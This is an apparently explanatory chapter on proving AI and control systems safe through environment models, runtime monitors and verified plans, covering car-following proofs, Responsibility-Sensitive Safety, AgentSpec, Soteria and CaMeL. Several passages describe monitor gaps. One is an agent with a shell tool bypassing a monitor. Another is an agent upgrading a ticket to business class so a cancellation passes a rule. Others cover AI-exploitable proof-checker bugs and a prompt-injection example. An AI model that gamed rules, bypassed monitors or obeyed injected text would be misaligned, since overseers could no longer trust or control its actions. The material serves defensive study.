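The safety proof for the following car assumes that the car can always brake at the rate B, that its controller receives the exact gap, and that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The proof applies to a real car only as far as these assumptions are true. Engineers have to check them by measuring brakes, tyres, sensors and traffic, because they cannot be established by more algebra.

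### What the model must cover for a car

The first assumption is about road grip. In the earlier example, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and B, the strongest possible braking, is 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 10 metres to stop closing in. At a gap of 20 metres, the envelope permits any acceleration. If rain has reduced the strongest possible braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres. From a gap of 20 metres, it will hit the car ahead at about 4.5 metres per second even if it brakes fully at once. The theorem is still true, but it assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, which the wet road does not allow.

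Engineers can use the wet-road value of B in the proof. The car then keeps a longer distance than it needs on most days, and the proof still doesn't apply on ice.

Sensor errors are easy to include if they have a known limit. Suppose the measured gap is within 1 metre of the true one and the measured closing speed is within 0.5 metres per second. When the sensors show 10 metres per second, the true speed may be 10.5, which gives a braking distance of 11.03 metres. The true gap may also be a metre shorter than the reading, so the car needs a reading above 12.03 metres instead of 10. But a one-metre limit describes only the noise of a sensor that has detected the car ahead, so it doesn't cover a camera system that mistakes a pale lorry for sky and reports an empty road.

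Assumptions about other drivers affect the result most. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car travels at 20 metres per second. If the front car keeps its speed, a gap of just over 10 metres is enough. If the front car may brake to a standstill at the same rate as the rear car, it stops after 40 metres and the rear car after 90, so the gap has to exceed 50 metres. If the model also lets a third car cut in two metres ahead, no gap is enough and no controller can be proved safe. Engineers therefore have to exclude some things that drivers do, for instance by assuming that everyone obeys certain traffic rules.

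Developers can also train a neural network to predict how a traffic scene will develop. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that good predictions are not enough for a safety case. Such a network may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case also has to establish what happens when visibility falls below the level the engineers assumed. The learned model usually does not include these assumptions and limits.

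### What the model must cover for an agent with tools

For the office assistant, the environment model consists mainly of the contracts for its tools. These contracts can be wrong without the assistant's trace showing it. Suppose the company's address book contains a mailing list that still includes someone who has left to join a competitor. An e-mail containing salary data can be sent to the list without violating the contract for `send_email`, because the list's address is in the address book, but the data still leaves the company. A supplier may also change what a tool does without changing its name or the form of its arguments.

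Other programs can act between the agent's steps. For example, the assistant may check that a file contains no salaries, but another program may replace the file before `send_email` attaches it. In a careful model, any file that the agent's software has not locked can change at any moment, so a proof can use only the facts that the software protects.

People are harder to model, because colleagues forward messages and customers follow instructions in unexpected ways. If the model allows people to do anything, nobody can prove that salary data stay inside the company once an employee has received them. To prove this, the owners have to assume that employees do not forward messages containing salary data.

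### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the environment model an explicit part of every safety claim. Its framework has three components. The world model, the paper's term for the environment model, describes what each output of the AI system would cause. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

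The specification takes its terms from the world model. A rule against harming people, for example, needs a model that includes people and how an action could affect them. Without a world model, a specification can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, as in open-loop verification. The verifier takes the specification, the world model, and either the AI system or a single output such as a plan. It returns a certificate that outsiders can check, which can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements of any kind, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's use of the term.

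Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system | Formal rules, written by hand, for a comprehensive set of safety properties |
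| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

At the highest level for the world model, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Most useful specifications do not hold in every possible world. Nobody can model people both accurately and legibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing them by a set of possible behaviours, just as the recurrence uses a set of responses to cover gusts of wind.

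They also calculate how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, a proof for the 50 steps of the cruise-control task gives a guarantee of 99.5 per cent. For an hour of driving with ten decisions a second, n is 36,000 and the guarantee falls to 2.7 per cent. The proof then no longer rules out a crash, though a crash may still be unlikely. The guarantee approaches zero as n grows, so a proof for all time gives no long-run guarantee about the real car unless ε is zero. Somebody also has to estimate ε from observations, because the proof cannot supply it.

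### The dispute over models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson, whose essay prompted the exchange about database servers, argues that nobody can write adequate models for the most serious threats from AI. One of his examples is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

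Dickson's hardest case is biology. One proposal he criticises calls for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make anything dangerous. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years, using rules that biologists do not yet know.

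Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both the DNA proposal and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that physics does have complete rules for everyday conditions. Experiments agree with the known laws away from black holes and the early universe, and engineers have coarser models of fluids, metals and circuits whose limits they understand. A proof also doesn't require a simulation. For example, the total energy of an ideal weight on a spring stays constant, which limits how far it can ever swing.

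But knowing the laws does not provide a usable model. Another participant in the discussion objected that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements made at the level where they work, such as the braking rate B, which comes from road tests and changes with the weather.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, gave a more useful reply. A model can be sound without being exact, because a proof often needs only a limit on some quantity. She suggests showing that a virus will not infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a cautious value of B makes a car brake unnecessarily.

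This answers the objection that the model has to be complete, but the limit must still be right. Somebody would have to show that the calculation never misses a pair of proteins that lets a virus in. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into human DNA.

He also objects that even with perfect rules, a prediction needs data on the present state of the world. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs exact starting data. The cruise-control proofs support her, since they cover every starting position of the front car from 90 to 110 metres. But engineers know which quantities matter for the car and can measure their ranges, while nobody could yet list the quantities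 that matter for a human immune system.

Dickson also doubts that a certificate would be easy to use. A buyer who receives a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the machine on the bench has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defect or hidden change. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with. Somebody would therefore still have to inspect a physical machine or trust its maker.

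Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, raises different objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the framework does not need a proof about the weights, because the verifier can check what the AI system proposes, such as a schedule for a power grid, regardless of which network produced it.

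Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that anyone who doubts a system is safe would still have to be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down in a model at least lets other people find the mistakes. She adds that a monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a backup controller when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds responds that planning for monitors would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

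He is right that the need for a monitor shows that the guarantee is conditional, but the monitor can still be useful. The proof establishes that the car is safe while certain assumptions hold, and the monitor checks those assumptions. It helps only if it detects a problem early enough. A car may discover that the road is icy only when it brakes, and by then the gap may be too short to stop in.

### Proving infrastructure and proving an agent

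Much of this dispute mixes the claim that people can prove specific pieces of infrastructure safe against attack, including attacks by AI systems, with the claim that they can prove a general agent safe in the world. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro said he was focused on infrastructure, while most of Dickson's examples concern effects on people and other living things.

The two claims need very different environment models. A program that checks passwords receives bytes from outside, and its proof can allow any bytes in any order. The proof therefore assumes almost nothing about the attacker and holds however clever the attacker is. But an agent's safety depends on what its actions do to everything they reach, including systems that nobody has listed.

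*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) supports the first claim with a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. But such proofs protect only what they cover. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge.

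Even the advocates limit the second claim. Ammann recommends the framework for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, where a powerful AI system would act only through a checker. She does not think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify formally. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that narrow, verified tools can replace general systems. He argues that the tools would often perform worse, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

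### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal is a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the framework, first directed it, and Ammann directs it now. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would work on methods for such guarantees.

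The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA cancelled a competition to train specialised AI systems for the work because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA, 2025). ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. According to the current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

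In early December 2026, the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The page also describes a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA was still building its toolkit, and the page did not present any system in use that comes with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a demonstration project, but the programme has not yet produced a public one that would settle the argument.

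ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for turning to cybersecurity, so the turn does not show that models of physical systems are impossible. But it does mean the programme will mostly test the claim about infrastructure.

### Where verified software has failed

Software is the easiest environment to model, because computers follow exact rules, but the model can still be wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes.

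Of the 16 bugs they found, eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found no protocol bugs, which unverified systems of this kind often have, so the developers' proofs had worked for the protocols they covered.

One bug arose because the proof for a system called Chapar assumed that every message arrives exactly once, but its servers sent messages in a way that can duplicate or lose them. Suppose a user stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in another place. If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, a server can overwrite "Request" with "NA". A third user then sees the reply but no request, the kind of inconsistency the proof was supposed to rule out.

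Another system, Verdi, relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's whole request. The call sometimes returns only part of it, and the server crashed. As with the office assistant, the developers had the wrong contract for a tool. One fault in the verification tools was worse, because an interruption at the wrong moment could make the checker report success for an incorrect program.

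The faulty connecting code was only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these connections that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about commercial software, but newer cases follow the same pattern.

In 2026, AI agents translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) presents the main theorem: compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone is weaker than it sounds, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, and it does not cover a malicious file that the compressor never produced.

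*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on this program in which an AI agent ran the code on 105 million generated inputs over about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

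The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers usually hold these numbers in 64 bits and start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program write far more. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct as part of their model of the machine.

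Proof checkers can fail too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, had at least two bugs that let an attacker prove false statements. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar used the other for a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a second, independently written checker also accepted the fake disproof. Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in each checker, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Using two checkers therefore gives good protection against accidental errors, but less against someone who looks for a weakness in both.

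A third problem, described in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), was a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. For one unusual operation on text, the logic gave an empty result but the compiled code gave the whole text. Anyone who used both results could derive a contradiction, and from it prove any statement. The kernel was not at fault, and a careful reader could have caught the problem because Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler.

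Lean's developers fixed these bugs within days. The bugs matter when an AI system writes the proof and gains something if it passes, but they do not cast doubt on proofs written in good faith. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AI systems are so good at exploiting these bugs.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The prediction about theorem proving has come true. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by its AI model Claude. According to Trail of Bits, the proof is 13 million lines of Lean. The classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills thousands of pages, has also had a computer-checked proof since 2026.

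Proofs about software are also becoming easier to produce. According to Ammann, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about one person-year for every 340 lines. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general AI models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44 and 27 per cent in two others.

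Some applications have followed, mostly in ordinary software. Besides the compression program, the company Runtime Verification described in August 2026 how it was using Lean to prove that code rewritten from Linux was free of a certain class of bugs. ARIA's eight projects will attempt larger targets. Such proofs can protect people from attacks, but they don't show that an AI agent behaves safely. Of the applications Omohundro expected, a few now exist for infrastructure and hardly any for agents in the physical world.

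The mathematical successes help explain the difference. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, everybody agrees on what it means, and it doesn't depend on a model of the environment. The proof for the following car was already short, but engineers still need a reliable value of B on tomorrow's road and a justified limit on what other drivers will do, neither of which a better theorem prover can supply.

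Dickson predicted this in 2024, when he wrote that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Ammann now argues similarly that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Her programme is therefore also funding ways for AI to help them do this, for example by finding hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

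AI can already do part of this work for software. In the attack on the compression program, the agent found a false assumption in Lean's runtime in less than a day because it could run the real program millions of times. Nobody can test a virus on people in this way, and a car has to be driven on real ice before anyone knows how it brakes there.

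## Checking each action while the agent runs

To certify a network in advance, Teuber and colleagues had to prove that it stays inside the control envelope in every state. No current tool can do this for a network with billions of weights, and the proof may fail for a smaller network because of a few bad states. Engineers can still let such a network drive if a small program, called a runtime monitor, compares each proposed acceleration with the envelope before the car carries it out. If the acceleration lies outside the envelope, a simple backup controller acts instead.

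The safety proof then covers the monitor and the backup, which together may fill a page of code. It holds for any network that proposes the actions, including one that was recently retrained or one that outputs random numbers.

### One cycle of the following car

With the earlier values, the car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and the controller decides every half second. The gap is 16 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and the network proposes full acceleration. The monitor calculates that after half a second, the gap would be 10.75 metres and the closing speed 11 metres per second. The car would then need 12.1 metres to stop closing in, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the backup controller brakes fully.

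Half a second later, the gap is 11.625 metres, the closing speed is 7.5, and the network proposes full acceleration again. This would leave a gap of 7.625 metres and a braking distance of 7.225, so the monitor allows it. The car then has only 40 centimetres to spare and has to brake hard at the next decision. A network that always proposes full acceleration therefore never causes a crash in this model, but the ride is uncomfortable for passengers.

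Some monitors replace a rejected action with the nearest permitted one. At the gap of 16 metres, the nearest permitted action would have been an acceleration of about 0.87 metres per second squared. This interferes less with the network, but it uses almost all of the margin, so the car would have to brake at nearly full force half a second later.

The monitor needs only a few multiplications per decision because it checks only the car's current state. Teuber and colleagues needed minutes to hours because they checked the same kind of condition in all states at once, but with their result, engineers know before the first journey whether the network will ever need correcting.

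### What has to be proved

The monitor must accept only actions that keep the system in the invariant. The earlier algebra proves this for the car's formula, but someone must still show that the program computes that formula and that rounding errors never make it accept an action the formula would reject.

The backup also has to be available in time. The car's monitor accepts an acceleration only if full braking afterwards would still prevent a crash, so full braking is always safe when the monitor rejects a proposal. If reading the sensors, running the network and checking its proposal take a tenth of a second, the car in the example is already a metre closer than the reading shows, and the monitor has to allow for that metre. If the network fails and proposes nothing, the backup has to take over at the deadline.

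Finally, no action may reach the car's engine or brakes without going through the monitor. A parking assistant with its own connection to the engine would break the guarantee, however good the monitor is. An agent with a shell tool can likewise bypass a monitor that examines only its calls to `send_email`.

Engineers used this arrangement long before they had controllers trained by machine learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, well-understood one. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

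Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), they automatically build the monitor, which they call a shield, from temporal logic rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the learner works, and in most of their experiments the agent also learned better with it. But someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state.

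### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The envelope for the following car assumes that the car in front keeps its speed, but no controller is provably safe if other drivers can do anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from this problem. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay off the road.

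Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore requires that the car never causes an accident, rather than that it is never in one. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules. A car must not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly, or assume that others will yield just because it has the right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

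The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum distance. Let r be the speed of the rear car and f the speed of the front car, both measured relative to the road. The rear car needs a response time T, during which it may still accelerate at up to A, and then brakes at B or harder. The front car brakes at D at most. The minimum distance is

rT + ½AT² + (r + AT)²/(2B) − f²/(2D),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers. If the front car is standing still, the last term disappears, and the values from the earlier example give the familiar limit of 17.35 metres.

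The distance the rear car must keep depends heavily on D. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the other values stay the same, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 55 metres. If the limit is 10, it is 66 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would be 111 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. The proof no longer holds if a driver brakes harder than D, so a larger D covers more situations but requires a longer following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what road users may expect of each other.

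If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a proper response. It may accelerate at up to A during the response time, but then has to brake at B or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start until the distance is safe. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. If the distance is safe at some moment, it would have to become unsafe before any collision. From then on, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The argument then repeats from there, so it covers journeys of any length.

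On a busy road, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for every other vehicle and obeys the lowest. This works because the rules never give a car conflicting duties. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked version of the proof, written in KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that Teuber and colleagues use. This version covers motion along the lane but not sideways, and it comes with monitors that check whether a simulated car behaves as the model assumes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive. This suits it to a monitor, since the network can choose the route, lane and speed as long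 as it meets the conditions.

### What "provably safe driving" proves

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim uses RSS to answer critics who think proofs are useless for systems that act in the physical world among people, though he does not claim that the method solves AI safety in general. Each layer of the car he describes has its own kind of evidence. The core of the operating system has a proof that rules out certain bugs and limits how long each computation can take. The sensors have known failure rates. A simple program, proved correct, restricts the neural network's output to what RSS permits. The network may still drive badly, for instance by hesitating at every junction, but it cannot break the RSS rules.

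Manheim defends the definition of safety by comparing it with how people judge each other. We call someone a safe driver if they drive defensively, even though another car could still crash into them. If a vandal removes a stop sign, we do not blame the driver who fails to stop.

Manheim is right that this turns "safe driving" into something engineers can prove about a car's decisions. They can prove that the car does not cause a crash, provided that its sensors are correct and others stay within the assumed limits, but not that no crash occurs. His essay originally said that if everyone follows the rules, the cars will only "have" accidents when their sensors are wrong. An edit changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. A court needs to know who caused a crash, but a passenger also wants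 to know how likely one is, and the theorem does not give that probability.

The sensors are the weakest layer. Self-driving cars typically use neural networks to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians, and if these networks wrongly report an empty road, the monitor approves full acceleration. Manheim considers sensor reliability a largely solved engineering problem, which is fair for a radar unit that stops working but not for these recognition errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect each object. This helps if the systems fail independently, but heavy snow can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

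### Monitors for agents that use tools

The law gives car makers a standard of care to formalise. For an agent with tools, the owners' policy has to take the place of that standard, and the monitor checks the agent's tool calls against it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for writing such a policy as rules, each with a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. The program can also end the run, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

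Checking a rule takes milliseconds. In tests with 750 risky programming tasks, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of the unsafe program runs. In a household benchmark with ten categories of dangerous tasks, an agent controlling a robot arm had carried out up to 79 per cent of the tasks in a category, and AgentSpec reduced this to zero in all ten.

These results show that the rules work for known dangers. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the zeros are weak evidence about dangers that nobody described. The household rules can be strict because there are few objects. For example, the robot may pour water only onto listed items, such as houseplants, so it may not pour water onto a laptop. The rules for programs look for suspicious patterns in the code, so they have the same weakness as lists of forbidden words. Rules written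 by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

AgentSpec's rules mostly concern the next action and the current situation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic, so its rules can refer to everything the agent has done so far. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the longer trace breaks a rule regardless of what the agent does next. It can check liveness rules only when the run ends, because no unfinished trace can break them.

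They tested seven language models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 calls in a prescribed order, and scored each run by the share of rules it satisfied, weighted by importance. One version of the monitor blocked a bad call and explained why, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This version helped most, raising the score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, but it can't guarantee that an agent follows the rules. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, lowered the score of three models because ending a run early leaves required steps undone.

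Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent halfway can do harm. Suppose an airline's agent has to move a customer to another flight. It cancels the old booking, and the monitor then blocks the new one because of a rule about payment, leaving the customer without a flight. An agent with tools has no action that is safe in every situation, as braking is for a car. To meet the requirement that a backup is always available, the monitor would have to block the cancellation unless the agent is guaranteed to be able to book the new flight.

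Estimating the risk of a violation can give an earlier warning. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from recorded runs how often each situation leads to a violation. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. Its estimates depend on the quality of the recorded runs, and they are probabilities rather than proofs. The alternative is to have the agent write its plan and to check all of it before the first call.

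### *Soteria*: a verified plan and a monitor

*Soteria*, from November 2026, combines such a plan with a monitor. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. A language model writes the plan as a transition system, a set of states connected by steps. Each step has a condition for when the agent may take it, and can include a tool call. In one plan, the agent looks up the reservation and calculates how long ago the customer booked. If the booking is at most 24 hours old, the agent cancels it. Otherwise, the agent refuses.

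The verifier Dafny then examines every path through the plan, using the conditions passed so far and the postconditions of earlier calls. It has to prove that

- every call satisfies its precondition,
- no state leaves the agent without a permitted next step, and
- every complete path obeys all the policy's rules.

The plan for RES123 fails because its cancellation path doesn't check whether any flights have already been flown, which the airline's cancellation rule requires. The verifier reports the broken rule, and the language model gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

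Long plans are harder to get right, so the system keeps a library of sub-plans for common procedures such as refunds. Each sub-plan has its own proof and contract, and the main plan can call it like a tool. With this library, 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks passed verification within the allowed number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Plans may not contain loops that return to an earlier state, because the verifier has to work through each plan in a finite order.

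A second language-model process, the executor, carries out the plan. It sees the remaining steps as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it can still choose any tool. The proof about the plan therefore doesn't guarantee what the executor will do, so a monitor checks every call. Suppose the executor tries to cancel RES123 without checking the flights. The monitor adds the call to the trace, finds that it would break the rule, blocks it, and reports the missing check. The executor makes the check, gets the answer "true", and tries the cancellation again, which the monitor now allows.

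After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result violates it, the monitor stops the run, because the contracts that the plan's proof depends on are wrong. At the end of the run, it checks whether any required step is missing, such as reading a file back after writing it.

A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan. If the customer asks in passing about a second reservation, the strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan. The normal mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

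The tests covered 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks that involve files and other software. Four language models attempted them under 98 rules. None of the models broke a rule in any run with *Soteria*. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first number is the percentage of tasks it completed without breaking a rule, and the number in brackets is the percentage it completed whether or not it broke a rule.

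| Method | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 52.0 (64.0) | 46.5 (53.5) | 11.6 (30.2) |
| A language model judges each call | 54.0 (70.0) | 38.6 (43.0) | 9.3 (20.9) |
| AgentSpec | 56.0 (62.0) | 37.7 (44.7) | 9.3 (27.9) |
| A monitor for behavioural contracts | 50.0 (56.0) | 29.8 (35.1) | 4.7 (20.9) |
| *Soteria* | 88.0 (88.0) | 90.4 (90.4) | 18.6 (18.6) |

Its success rate, averaged over all models and task sets, was 1.7 times that of the best rival. The difference was large in the shop partly because Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. When a plan named the next step, Opus completed the exchange.

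The monitor eliminated the violations. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules 12 times in the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 22 times. With planning, an airline task with Opus cost 80 cents instead of 32, because the system writes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, a task cost 43 cents instead of 97.

### What "conformance" leaves out

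Full conformance in these tests means that no run broke any of the 98 rules. The monitor enforces the same rules, so the result confirms that the monitor works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the agents followed the companies' policies. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

An agent could obey the formula for one of the airline rules and still defeat the rule's purpose. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class tickets, and the formula accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed business class. In one run without a monitor, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class and then cancelled it, which the policy does not permit. The formula would accept this workaround if the agent looked the ticket up again after upgrading it and before cancelling.

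The rules also cover only tool calls, so an agent can give a customer false information about a refund without breaking any of them. The monitor detects a wrong tool contract only if a call's result contradicts it.

Conformance does not guarantee that the customer gets what they asked for. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 35.1 per cent of the shop tasks with *Soteria*. The improvement in success rate over simpler monitors can also be small. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with this model and only three attempts per plan, *Soteria* averaged a success rate of 50.8 per cent, against 48.0 for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run of the 50 tasks, while *Soteria* had none.

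### Restricting where data can go

An agent also reads text that its owners did not write, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer's e-mail might contain the sentence "send me the salary file", and the language model may obey it as if it came from the user. A monitor that enforces rules stops the agent only if a rule forbids the action the attacker asks for.

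CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops such text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that contains all the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the owners' rules.

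Suppose a user asks the office assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Anna's e-mail. The program finds the e-mail, has the second model extract the address, and sends the notes there. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to send the salary file, the program doesn't send it, because it has no step for doing so. An attacker could still put a false address into the e-mail. The address's label shows that it came from an untrusted source, and the interpreter blocks the sending if the notes' label does not permit the recipient to read them.

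This helps with the earlier problem that a checker cannot trace salary data once the assistant has reworded it. The interpreter can label whatever the second model produces according to what that model has read, so it does not have to recognise the data in the new text. However, a harmless sentence based on the salary file may get the same label as the salaries themselves.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together, where an instruction hidden in a database could otherwise pass from one agent to the next. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, so a verifier can check the program before it runs, including whether required steps will eventually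 happen.

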